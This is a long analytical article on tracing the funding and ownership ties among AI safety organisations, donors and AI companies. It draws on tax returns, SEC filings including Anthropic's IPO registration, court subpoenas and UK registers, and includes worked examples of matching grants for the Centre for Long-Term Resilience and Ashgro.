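Recipients sometimes name donors that the records omit. In its article on Anthropic's staff, Transformer disclosed that Longview had donated to its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The editors added this disclosure on 12 March, after publication, so a copy saved before then would not include it.

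Macroscopic is harder to trace. *Macroscopic Ventures*, a page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives a total of around $30 million in grants for 2025. It names four past recipients, including the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation, but gives no amounts or dates. Macroscopic also invested in the AI company Anthropic.

The funder now called Macroscopic started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, with assets of around $200 million. Its clearest amounts come from 2021, for which EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* lists commitments of $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a research laboratory. A search for "Macroscopic" alone would miss both commitments.

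Manifund lists Macroscopic's expected AI safety giving for 2026 as $100 million. But Macroscopic's Idealist profile, *Macroscopic Ventures*, gives a combined total for grants and investments of up to $100 million a year, which also covers animal welfare and other risks to society. Its AI safety grants alone may therefore be well below $100 million.

If the 2025 totals are about right, these public lists itemise less than 2 percent of the $90 million that the two organisations moved that year. Some of the rest may appear in recipients' announcements or in the donors' own filings. If a map shows no tie to either organisation, that is therefore very weak evidence that none exists.

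### Gifts from AI company staff

Donations by AI company employees could soon be a major source of money for safety groups, since Anthropic's co-founders have pledged most of their wealth and many of their colleagues are also likely to give. Charity tax records are a poor way to track this money. Even a private foundation's return, which names its donors, does not list their employers.

Political donations are much easier to trace. Federal campaigns must report the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200. Transformer used these filings to count $401,250 in donations from Anthropic employees to campaigns supporting four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. A map could therefore include an engineer's $500 campaign donation but miss the same person's $5 million gift to an evaluator.

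A lab employee's unnamed gift to an evaluator would matter because the evaluator may have to judge the donor's employer. Anthropic's risk policy, updated in February 2026, requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the update, wrote that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do such reviews.

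In March, Transformer reported these policies:

| Organisation | Policy on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR | Refuses money from the companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses money from companies that build the most advanced models and from their employees |
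| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI | No published conflict-of-interest policy on donations from these companies' employees |

Under its stated rule, METR could accept a gift from an engineer who has no dealings with it. METR told Transformer that it is generally much stricter in practice and has declined donations to protect its impartiality. Outsiders can't check this because refused gifts leave no public record.

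These policies also depend on the recipient knowing who the donor is. Donor-advised funds commonly let donors stay anonymous even to the charity they support, so an evaluator that wants to exclude AI company staff may have to refuse all anonymous gifts. Pooled funds can also hide the tie. Coefficient Giving invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. If an Anthropic employee joined one, the grants database would list the fund and the recipient, but not the employee.

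### Free computing credits

AI companies also support evaluators with free model access and usage credits. METR has acknowledged receiving both, although it takes no payment from companies for its evaluations. So an evaluator can truthfully report that it accepts no money from a company while relying on it for expensive resources.

Credits can be worth a lot. Anthropic offers rare-disease researchers up to $50,000 in Claude credits over six months. Evaluators may need much more or less, depending on how many tests they run. The credits cost the company less than their list price, because it pays only for the computing.

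Gifts of credits or free model access may not appear on tax returns at all. The IRS tells charities not to count donated services, or the free use of equipment and facilities, as contributions on Schedule A, and free model access probably falls under this rule. An evaluator's published report on a model is a better source, because it may describe what access the company provided and on what terms. A map should record credits separately from grants, since a missing dollar amount does not mean the support was small.

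### The argument over donor privacy

Donors may want privacy because publicity can be dangerous. The leading case is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021. California required charities that raised money in the state to give its attorney general their Schedule B, including donors' names. The state was supposed to keep the forms confidential but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online. The foundation, a conservative charity, presented evidence that its supporters had faced bomb threats, stalking and violence.

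The Court voted six to three to strike down the requirement for all charities. The majority held that a state's demand for donors' names must be closely tailored to an important purpose. California collected the forms from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to investigate fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that many donors face no threat and that the Court should have required evidence of a real burden before striking down the whole rule.

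The foundation's sister organisation, Americans for Prosperity (2019), had already supported the IRS's plan to stop collecting donors' names from advocacy groups, arguing that tax officials did not need the names and that collecting them raised constitutional concerns. Campaign Legal Center (2020) replied that the change would invite illegal foreign spending in US elections and make campaign finance laws harder to enforce. The IRS went ahead with the change.

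Both disputes were about confidential reports to officials, so neither settles how much the public should know. After *Bonta*, a law requiring all policy groups to publish their donors would be hard to defend as constitutional, although the Court has upheld disclosure rules for election spending.

The case for disclosure is strongest when a donor stands to gain from the policy a group promotes. A legislator who hears a nonprofit argue for stricter AI rules would want to know if an affected company or one of its competitors had paid for the work. A company also has much less to fear from harassment than a private individual does. Disclosing corporate donors and the very largest individual ones would give readers most of what they need to judge a group's independence, with less loss of privacy than naming everyone.

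Nonprofits could publish more without naming anyone. If a charity reported that its three largest donors supplied 50, 10 and 5 percent of its money, readers would learn much more about its independence than they can from Schedule A. They still couldn't tell whether two charities had the same donor, so this would add little to a map of ties.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand funding information that nonprofits did not have to publish. Elon Musk was suing the company over its move away from its charitable origins, and OpenAI subpoenaed several small groups that had criticised its plans. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* describes two 15-page subpoenas, one for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and one for its founder, Tyler Johnston. OpenAI asked for all of the group's funding sources, including when and how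 much each donor gave. Johnston called the breadth of the request "egregious".

OpenAI also subpoenaed the AI policy nonprofit Encode and its lawyer, Nathan Calvin. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He denied that OpenAI was trying to pressure supporters of SB 53, a California AI safety bill.

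The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the groups of avoiding questions about "who is really funding them". Calvin replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that people at Encode simply cared about the issue. Encode and the Midas Project have both denied that Musk funds them. Public tax records could not settle the question, because a gift from Musk or one of his companies could reach a nonprofit without his name appearing in its public return.

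*OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that on 15 January 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Musk's claims against OpenAI and sent them to a jury trial set for late April. It is less clear what happened to the subpoenas for donor information. They do not appear to have made any group's full donor list public. Recipients can object to a subpoena, negotiate a narrower request or hand over documents, which normally go to the lawyers and not to the public. An analyst can search the court's docket for motions about the subpoenas and for trial exhibits, either of which could contain funding details that no tax return shows.

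## Who owns shares in the AI companies

A private US company doesn't have to publish any breakdown of its owners, whereas a charity's tax return at least shows how much donors gave in total. Until autumn 2026, outsiders knew the size of very few shareholdings in Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November, but OpenAI is still private.

### What a private company has to disclose

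Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's main operating company. Delaware's public file on a company contains its charter, which sets out the types of shares it can issue, and annual reports that name its directors. The file doesn't include the list of shareholders, which the company keeps itself. Shareholders have a right to inspect that list for a proper purpose, such as investigating mismanagement, but journalists and researchers who don't own shares do not.

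A company that raises money privately usually files a short notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The form lists the company's executives and directors, the amount raised and the number of investors. It doesn't name the investors, so a reader might learn that 31 of them put $200 million into an AI company but not whether any of them also funds the company's evaluators.

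From January 2024, the US Corporate Transparency Act required many companies to tell the Treasury who controlled them or owned at least 25 percent of them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the US. The exemption made little difference to people mapping ownership, because the reports were confidential and the law had never covered large operating companies. The threshold would also have missed most venture investments, as the UK's 25 percent rule does.

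Even a company's own list of shareholders may not name the people whose money is invested. Investors often pool their money in a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold one investment. If 80 people buy Anthropic shares through such a vehicle, Anthropic's list names only the vehicle.

### What Anthropic's listing revealed

Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement, usually Form S-1, with the SEC. According to Allocations, a firm that sets up investment vehicles, the statement includes an ownership table covering directors, top executives and anyone who owns more than 5 percent. The company can first submit a confidential draft. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had done so on 1 June, but the filing did not become public until 26 October, less than four weeks before trading began.

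In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon did not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owned, and that estimates based on Amazon's accounts put it in the mid-to-high teens. Anthropic's preliminary filing later projected that Amazon would own 14.7 percent and Google 13.7 percent after the offering (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the final figures as 14.6 and 13.4 percent. The earlier estimates for Amazon were close, especially since the new shares reduced its percentage.

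Estimates of the founders' wealth were less accurate. In May, after a funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, Forbes' *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each* estimated each founder's wealth at $16.6 billion. The filing then showed that each founder had about 240 million shares, which *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) valued at $14 billion. If both articles used the same valuation of the company, Forbes' estimate was almost a fifth too high.

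Analysts can sometimes infer who is selling shares when a company's announcement doesn't name the sellers. Anthropic (2026) announced that "certain selling stockholders" were selling 23,648,646 shares in the offering. Six days earlier, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, had reported that the founders would sell $1.75 billion of stock. The shares divide into seven equal blocks of 3,378,378, each worth about $250 million at $74 a share. The seven founders were therefore almost certainly the only sellers, and at the final price of $83 they received about $1.96 billion before fees. Analysts can check this in the prospectus, the part of the filing written for investors, which has to name the sellers.

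The ownership table leaves out most other shareholders because the threshold for listing them is 5 percent of Anthropic, which was worth more than $50 billion at the offer price. The venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed each held a stake worth $25 billion, about half that amount, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). The filing also doesn't name ordinary employees. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that they held about 1.8 billion share options and more than 1.1 billion other share awards, but these are totals for thousands of people.

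News reports also imply different share counts for Anthropic. Cameron put the company's value at $1.27 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, when the share price was $97.17, which implies about 13 billion shares. Dina reported a value of $1.6 trillion at the end of the week, which implies about 18 billion. The lower count may omit staff options or non-voting shares. One founder's 240 million shares are 1.8 percent of the company on the lower count and 1.3 percent on the higher one, so a map should record the number of shares as well as the percentage.

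### Shares with votes and shares with profits

Owning part of Anthropic and controlling it are separate matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None on most matters | Yes |
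| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic's shares but have no general voting rights. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, though it has no financial stake. Its first five trustees, whom Anthropic named in 2023, included Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, and Paul Christiano, who had earlier advised Open Philanthropy. Both have since left the trust. A map based only on money would omit these ties between AI safety organisations and the trust.

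Google and six other companies also bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the offering. Zinner lists the others as Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Five of the seven already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Suppliers' contracts can give them rights that their shares do not, for example when rent goes unpaid.

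### What other listings and later filings can show

SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI with its own shares in February 2026. SpaceX went public in June and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its filings cover the owners of the whole group, so a reader can't tell which of them got their shares through xAI and which invested in the rocket business. Musk also belongs on a map of AI safety donors, because he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015.

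OpenAI had also confidentially submitted a draft filing by June, but its listing has slipped to 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. OpenAI will have no public ownership table until it files publicly.

Some shareholders of listed companies must also file regular or ongoing reports. Directors and executives must report most trades and gifts of their company's shares within two business days. These reports should show whether Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, are giving away their shares as they have pledged, though the reports may not name the recipients. Institutions that manage more than $100 million in listed shares must publish a list of most of their holdings every quarter. Some large foundations may have to do this, but a donor who personally manages only their own money does not. The first lists that include Anthropic are due in mid-February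 2027.

The offering came to 1.127 billion shares, according to Anthropic (2026). Public records will not name most of the new shareholders, because investors normally hold listed shares through brokers, whose names appear instead.

### Early investors who also fund AI safety

Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, is the best evidence that some AI safety funders also own shares in AI companies. Dario Amodei approached Jaan Tallinn early that year, according to *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", Forbes.kz, 2026, in Russian). Tallinn led the $124 million round. The EA Forum lists Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, among the other investors.

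Four of these five investors appear in Manifund's table, either directly or through a funder they back. Tallinn backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz backs Coefficient Giving, Schmidt backs Schmidt Sciences, and Macroscopic is itself listed. These four funders account for about 64 percent of what the table's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. Adding the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI, brings the total to 77 percent. These percentages are rough because some grants appear twice in the table and some investors may have sold their shares.

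Investors' names come from announcements and press reports, which rarely include how much each investor contributed. In May, Anthropic (2026) named four lead investors in a $65 billion round but did not disclose how much each contributed. Totals can also conflict. *EA Forum* lists $704 million for Anthropic's first two rounds, while *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) puts early funding at $1.1 billion. The higher figure may include later investments.

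Tallinn talks openly about his investment, but its size is not public. *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026), in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, estimated his fortune at €15.5 billion on the day trading began, up from €10.3 billion a few months earlier. Even if all of that were Anthropic stock, it would amount to about 205 million shares at the offer price, or between 1.1 and 1.6 percent of the company. He is therefore probably far below the 5 percent threshold at which Anthropic would have had to name him in its ownership table.

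Moskovitz reportedly moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Anthropic's value has multiplied since then, so the stake could now be worth several billion dollars if the vehicle kept it. An analyst should record the $500 million figure with its date.

### Holdings revealed by courts and a restructuring

The bankruptcy of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, produced the most detailed record of any early Anthropic holding. Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's second funding round, in 2022, and *EA Forum* lists him and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh as investors. After FTX collapsed that November, court filings showed that its group of companies had paid $500 million for its stake in Anthropic. By early 2024 that stake was just under 8 percent of the company.

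The bankruptcy managers sold the shares to repay customers. In March 2024 they reported selling about 29.5 million shares to two dozen buyers for $884 million, and they later sold the remaining 15 million or so for $452 million. Their filings listed each buyer and the amount it bought. The largest buyer, a company owned by Abu Dhabi's state investor Mubadala, bought about $500 million worth. FTX's charitable fund had also given money for AI safety, so for part of 2022 the group was both a safety funder and a major Anthropic shareholder. Both ties belong on a map of 2022 but not on a current one.

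A program can't directly compare share counts from different years. In the FTX record, about 44.5 million shares were almost 8 percent of Anthropic in 2024, but a founder's 240 million shares are now less than 2 percent. Anthropic must have split its shares since then, replacing each one with several.

Lawsuits can also reveal a holding, but usually only one that matters to the case. In May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, Forbes reported. That would be about 3.5 percent of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation. His testimony didn't give the number or type of shares. Brockman's name appears in OpenAI's early tax returns, but they contain nothing about shares in the business.

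The OpenAI Foundation has the largest holding of any AI safety funder. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would own about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. OpenAI did not break down the last group, which could include people who fund AI safety. The foundation later reported on its tax return that its equity was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, 26 percent would be worth about $222 billion, but the foundation's percentage has probably fallen because OpenAI has issued new shares since the restructuring.

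### Investment lists on Form 990-PF

Private foundations have to report their investments as well as their grants. They list their shareholdings in a schedule to Form 990-PF, with book value and year-end market value. These filings are the closest thing to a regular public record of a funder's stake in a private company.

The gap between the two values can be very large. Suppose a foundation bought AI company shares for $2 million in 2021 and they are now worth $600 million. Its tax return could list both figures on one line, and a program that read the wrong column would make the holding look minor even though it is worth more than the foundation's yearly grants. The market value of unlisted shares is also an estimate, usually based on the last funding round.

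Foundations that invest through a venture capital fund may list only the fund. An entry such as "Harbor Growth Partners IV, $40 million" would not show whether any of the money was in OpenAI. The analyst would need the venture fund's list of investments, which is rarely public. Mutual funds, which sell shares to ordinary savers, do publish their lists of investments.

Good Ventures' investment list is the obvious place to look for shares linked to Coefficient Giving, but it covers only what Good Ventures owns, not any shares that Moskovitz owned personally or put into another nonprofit. Public charities disclose less, because the ordinary Form 990 lets them group private shares under a heading such as "closely held equity interests". If a donor gave Anthropic shares to an evaluator that was a public charity, the evaluator's return might show the gift's value without naming Anthropic.

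### What a shareholding adds to a map

A donor might own shares in an AI company and also fund a nonprofit that tests the company's models. The donor is then tied to the company directly as an owner and indirectly through the nonprofit. The donor's grant list shows the payment to the nonprofit, but not the shares or the nonprofit's work for the company.

Such a donor could lose money if the evaluator does its job well. If the donor has $1 billion in shares and a critical report lowers the price by 2 percent, the donor loses $20 million. Even if the donor never interferes, an evaluator that knows about the shares may choose its words more carefully, and the donor may sincerely prefer groups that think well of the company.

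A pledge to charity weakens this concern but doesn't remove it. If the donor has already put 80 percent of the shares into a charitable vehicle, the donor personally loses only $4 million. The vehicle loses the other $16 million, which it could have spent on grants, so people who want to fund more AI safety work still have a reason to want a high share price. A donor who has only promised to give shares away later still controls them. A map should therefore distinguish shares already given away from shares only pledged.

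Tallinn's public statements don't clearly favor his financial interests. In December 2026 he told the BBC that AI training "needs to stop" (Dina 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). A halt would probably hurt Anthropic, which investors value for its future models. But Tallinn said that current models could stay in use, and critics of the industry argue that its biggest developers want rules that protect their lead. His position is better evidence about his own motives than about those of other funders with shares, and it doesn't show how his shareholding affects groups that hope for his money.

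### Unknown holdings and unknown sizes

Maps often leave out a shareholding whose size is unknown, which makes it look the same as no shareholding at all. It is better to draw the tie and leave the amount blank, with a range where the evidence allows one. The holdings most relevant to AI safety funding currently look like this:

| Holder | Company | Evidence | What is known about the size |
|---|---|---|---|
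| Tallinn | Anthropic | Funding reports and his own statements | Probably below 1.6 percent |
| Moskovitz | Anthropic | Funding reports | About $500 million moved to a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025; current size unknown |
| Macroscopic | Anthropic | Funding reports | Unknown, and it may have sold some or all |
| Eric Schmidt | Anthropic | Funding reports | Unknown, and he may have sold some or all |
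| FTX group | Anthropic | Bankruptcy filings | Almost 8 percent in early 2024, all since sold |
| Anthropic's founders | Anthropic | Registration statement | About 240 million shares each before the offering |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI | Restructuring announcement and tax return | About 26 percent in October 2025 |

For most other donors, there is no evidence either way. The map should mark their shareholdings as unknown rather than zero, because no public source would reliably reveal a small stake in a private company.

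### Statements about conflicts of interest

Funders and nonprofits could fill some of these gaps by publishing the financial interests of their staff and donors. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, did this in a February 2023 essay on AI companies. He disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, owned significant equity in Anthropic and OpenAI. No grant page listed either tie, and he did not give the size of the holdings. The size of the Anthropic holding became public more than three years later, in the registration statement.

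Most institutional policies reveal less about shareholdings. Coefficient Giving keeps its staff's disclosures internal, and a staff policy doesn't necessarily cover donors, whose holdings may be far larger. Anthropic describes the trustees who elect most of its board as "financially disinterested" and has a similar rule for outside reviewers. Such rules are useful, but readers usually have to trust that someone has checked compliance.

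METR's published rules on accepting money from AI companies and their executives address donations. Shares that an evaluator's staff kept from an earlier job are a separate matter, and can give a company direct power over a former employee. In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded the nonprofit AI Futures Project, refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI then released former staff from the terms.

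A useful statement would list each company in which a person or their household owns shares, the value of those shares as a range on a given date, and whether the owner has given any away. Senior US officials already report investments this way, using ranges such as $1 million to $5 million, which can protect some privacy. Funders could publish the same information about their main donors.

Now that Anthropic is public, a statement that someone has "no financial interest" in the company should specify whether it covers index funds. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December 2026. Anyone with a fund that tracks the index, including many people who work for evaluators, will then own a little of Anthropic.

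## Joining the records: matches, conflicts and false hubs

No single record covers every kind of tie, so a map of AI safety organisations has to combine several, which causes new problems. A recipient may have different names in a funder's list and a company register, and one payment may appear in three places. A charity that only passes money along can look like a hub, a node with far more ties than most.

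### A procedure for joining

The analyst first has to decide whether the map's nodes will represent legal entities, which show who is responsible for the money, or projects, which show who does the work. Recording both in separate columns is safest, because it lets the analyst draw either map later.

The next step is to match organisations by their official numbers, which are the tax number in the US and the company or charity number in Britain. For people, the best equivalents are an ORCID for authors and the month of birth for UK directors. Founders Pledge, for example, is a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away. Its page in 360Giving's search tool for grants data, *Founders Pledge Ltd*, lists charity number 1162201, company number 08565148 and the shorter name "Founders Pledge" under one organisation. A program that relied on the shorter name could confuse the charity with Founders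 Pledge Inc, a US charity in the same group that files its own returns.

The analyst should match records by name last, and should check previous names too. The Charity Commission's *Founders Pledge Ltd* lists "Founders for Good Ltd" as a previous name. That explains a 2021 row in the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) table, which shows a recommendation of $171,000 for a parliamentary group, with "Founders for Good" as the receiving charity. If only the name matches, the analyst should look for another match, such as an address, a director or an amount.

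Every tie needs a date, with a note of what the date refers to. A funder may recommend a grant in November, pay it in January and report it to the IRS almost two years later. Dates also help identify duplicates. If two sources describe the same grant, the map should have one tie with both sources attached.

A finished entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Donor | Future of Life Institute (FLI) |
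| Payee | Founders Pledge |
| Project | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Project's legal entity | Alpenglow Group Limited, company number 12308171 |
| Amount | $769,000, recommended |
| Date | SFF round for the second half of 2023 |
| Sources | SFF's table and FLI's grant page |
| Reason for treating them as one grant | Same donor, recipient and amount |

The last field lets the analyst remove the weaker matches later and see whether the map changes.

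### Following the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a British think tank that advises governments on extreme risks, including those from AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended money for it in seven rounds:

| Round | Organisation as listed | Receiving charity | Amount, including matching pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first half | Alpenglow Group Limited | The Centre for Effective Altruism | $1,013,000 |
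| 2021, second half | Alpenglow Group Limited | The Centre for Effective Altruism | $885,000 |
| 2022, first half | Alpenglow Group Limited | The Centre for Effective Altruism | $908,000 |
| 2023, second half | The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited) | Founders Pledge | $829,000 |
| 2024 | The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | Founders Pledge, Inc. | $1,083,000 |
| 2025 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | Founders Pledge, Inc. | $565,000 |
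| 2026 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | Founders Pledge, Ltd. | $1,082,000 |

The rows total $6,365,000. A search for "Long-Term Resilience" would miss the first three, which hold 44 percent of the money. The 2023 row gives both names, so it connects the older grants to the newer ones. At this stage the records show the donors, the project and the intended payee, but not whether anyone paid.

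**US tax returns.** SFF's 2023 money for CLTR, $829,000, should have passed through Founders Pledge. GrantExec's *Founders Pledge Inc*, a page for grant seekers, shows the 20 largest grants from the US charity's tax return for that year. CLTR is not among them, although the smallest is $565,000 and a single grant of $829,000 would have made the list. The list does include $837,200 to Founders Pledge Ltd, the British charity, for "general support". That is only $8,200 more than SFF's figure for CLTR, so the grant probably includes money to be passed on to CLTR in London. A reader with only the tax return would have no reason to connect this grant to CLTR.

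According to ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc*, the US charity filed the private foundations' form for 2023 but the ordinary Form 990 for 2024. Form 990 usually omits the names of donors and foreign recipients, so the US return probably includes less about the 2024 grant to CLTR, even though that grant was larger than the 2023 grant.

The British and American records conflict on this change. Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024), which the trustees approved in September 2025, still calls the US charity a private foundation. That description may be out of date. For tracing grants, the form the charity filed matters more, because it determines what the public can see.

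CLTR appears on the Companies House register only as Alpenglow Group Limited. The register's *Company Overview for ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED (12308171)* gives the exact dates on which seven directors joined and three of them left. It lists occupations such as "Researcher" and "Ai Policy Specialist", but no employers. Saved copies of this page go out of date quickly. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a commercial page built on the same register, shows two more directors joining in November 2024 and another leaving that December.

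Endole also reports that one CLTR director, Richard Parr, has a role at Longview Inc. Ltd, which SFF's table lists as the payee for a $700,000 grant to Longview Philanthropy. This tie between CLTR and Longview doesn't appear in any of the funders' grant lists. It doesn't show that Longview has recommended money for CLTR. Endole doesn't say what Parr's role at Longview is or give its dates, so the analyst should look up his appointments at Companies House before adding the tie to the map.

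CLTR had £3.84 million in cash and 15 employees at the end of November 2024, but its income doesn't appear. Its liabilities nearly equalled its assets, leaving net assets of £272. Charities and companies often treat grants for future work as liabilities until they do the work, which may explain this. Endole labels the company "micro", with a balance sheet under £500,000, although the same page lists assets of £3.93 million.

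SFF pays CLTR (Alpenglow) through a charity, Founders Pledge, which suggests that CLTR is not a charity itself. In that case, the Charity Commission's register covers only Founders Pledge. None of the eight people who served as its trustees in 2024 is listed as a CLTR director.

In the accounts, the group's grants for 2024 total £148.9 million. SFF's recommendation for CLTR that year would be about 0.6 percent of this, so we can't learn anything useful about CLTR from the total. The total also combines the British, American and German charities. Accountants remove payments between members of a group when they combine its accounts, so a transfer from New York to London would appear in the US return but not in the British total. Adding the two countries' grants together would count the American ones twice.

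The largest single grant to CLTR is outside this chain. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* describes a grant of £4 million over three years, plus a promise to match CLTR's fundraising up to another £3 million. The page converts the two sums to dollars at different exchange rates, about $1.28 and $1.33 to the pound, so an analyst should compare the amounts in pounds. If one of Jaan Tallinn's gifts through SFF counted towards the match, it would also release money from Open Philanthropy.

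Future of Life Institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* lists a grant of $769,000 that is already in SFF's 2023 row, so it is a second source for an existing tie. Dustin Moskovitz contributed $3,000 of the money in SFF's 2026 row. On a map that ignores amounts, that contribution would count as much as Open Philanthropy's £4 million, most of which probably also came from Moskovitz and his wife.

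### When the payer is not the funder

The same 2023 return shows Founders Pledge Inc giving large sums to AI safety groups and related projects. Several match SFF's recommendations closely:

| Recipient in the tax return | Amount | SFF recommendations that add up to it |
|---|---|---|
| ALLFED Institute | $1,586,000 | $427,000 from 2022 and $1,159,000 from 2023 |
| Manifold for Charity | $1.24m | $1,241,000 |
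| Centre for Effective Altruism USA | $1.10m | $1,097,000, for the Long-Term Future Fund and three teams |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | $1.05m | $1,049,000, for three projects |
| Center for AI Safety | $909,000 | $909,000 |
| Open Collective Foundation | $565,000 | $565,000, for The Unjournal |

Six matches this close are very unlikely to be coincidence. The grants total about $6.4 million, a fifth of what Founders Pledge Inc gave that year, and SFF's table lists Tallinn as the donor for all of them. A map built from the tax return alone would show Founders Pledge as a leading funder of these groups, when it was mainly carrying out someone else's choices.

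Other grants in the return have no match in SFF's table and may have come from different donors. One is $1 million for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon. This could be an instalment of the $3 million that Macroscopic, under an earlier name, committed to a laboratory at that university in 2021. Another is $1 million for Meridian Prime, which also received OpenAI's money for the AI Safety Fund. Tallinn backed that fund and may have paid his share through the charity. The charity's full return for 2023 should name its large donors, which would let an analyst check both guesses.

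The two records also disagree about payees. SFF lists other receiving charities, the Effective Ventures Foundation and the Ronin Institute, for two of the three projects in the Players Philanthropy Fund row. The tax return is better evidence of where the money went, since SFF's table records what SFF intended. The return also lists a fourth project in that row, although SFF's three recommendations account for almost all the money.

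Some amounts don't match. Intellispect's *Founders Pledge Inc*, another page based on the 2023 return, lists $1,846,000 for the "ARC Evals team" at the Alignment Research Center. SFF had recommended $3,247,000 for that team in the first half of the year. The remaining $1.4 million may have gone through another charity or in another year. The team later became the evaluator METR, so a search for "METR" would find neither record.

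### Ashgro, a false hub

Projects without a legal entity of their own create a similar problem on the receiving side. In the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named the fiscal sponsor Ashgro as the payee for seven awards and half of an eighth:

| Project | Amount due to Ashgro |
|---|---|
| Medronho | $564,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program (half) | $296,500 |
| AI Safety Camp | $200,000 |
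| Agent Foundations Field Network, technical research | $165,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 |
| Alignment Ecosystem Development | $91,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, algorithm design | $79,000 |
| Catalyze Impact | $74,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,609,500** |

Ashgro is the payee for the most awards in that round, followed by Lightcone Infrastructure with five, including its own. But Ashgro didn't choose the projects it receives money for, and most of the money isn't for its own use. At its usual fee of 5 to 10 percent, it would keep between $80,000 and $161,000.

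Betweenness, a common measure of a node's importance, counts how often the node lies on the shortest path between two others. Tallinn, Ashgro and the six projects that depend on Ashgro alone (counting the two Agent Foundations awards as one project) can be mapped in two ways. If the map follows payments, it links Tallinn to Ashgro and Ashgro to each project, so the paths between all 21 pairs among Tallinn and the projects run through Ashgro. If the map instead links Tallinn directly to each project, Ashgro disappears, and the paths between all 15 pairs of projects run through Tallinn.

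The second map is better for finding out who funds AI safety, but the first is still useful because it shows which projects share a sponsor. A sponsor can refuse a grant, and Ashgro usually employs its projects' staff. If Ashgro closed, all these projects would need a new sponsor at the same time. Recording the sponsor as a detail of each grant keeps this information without turning Ashgro into a hub.

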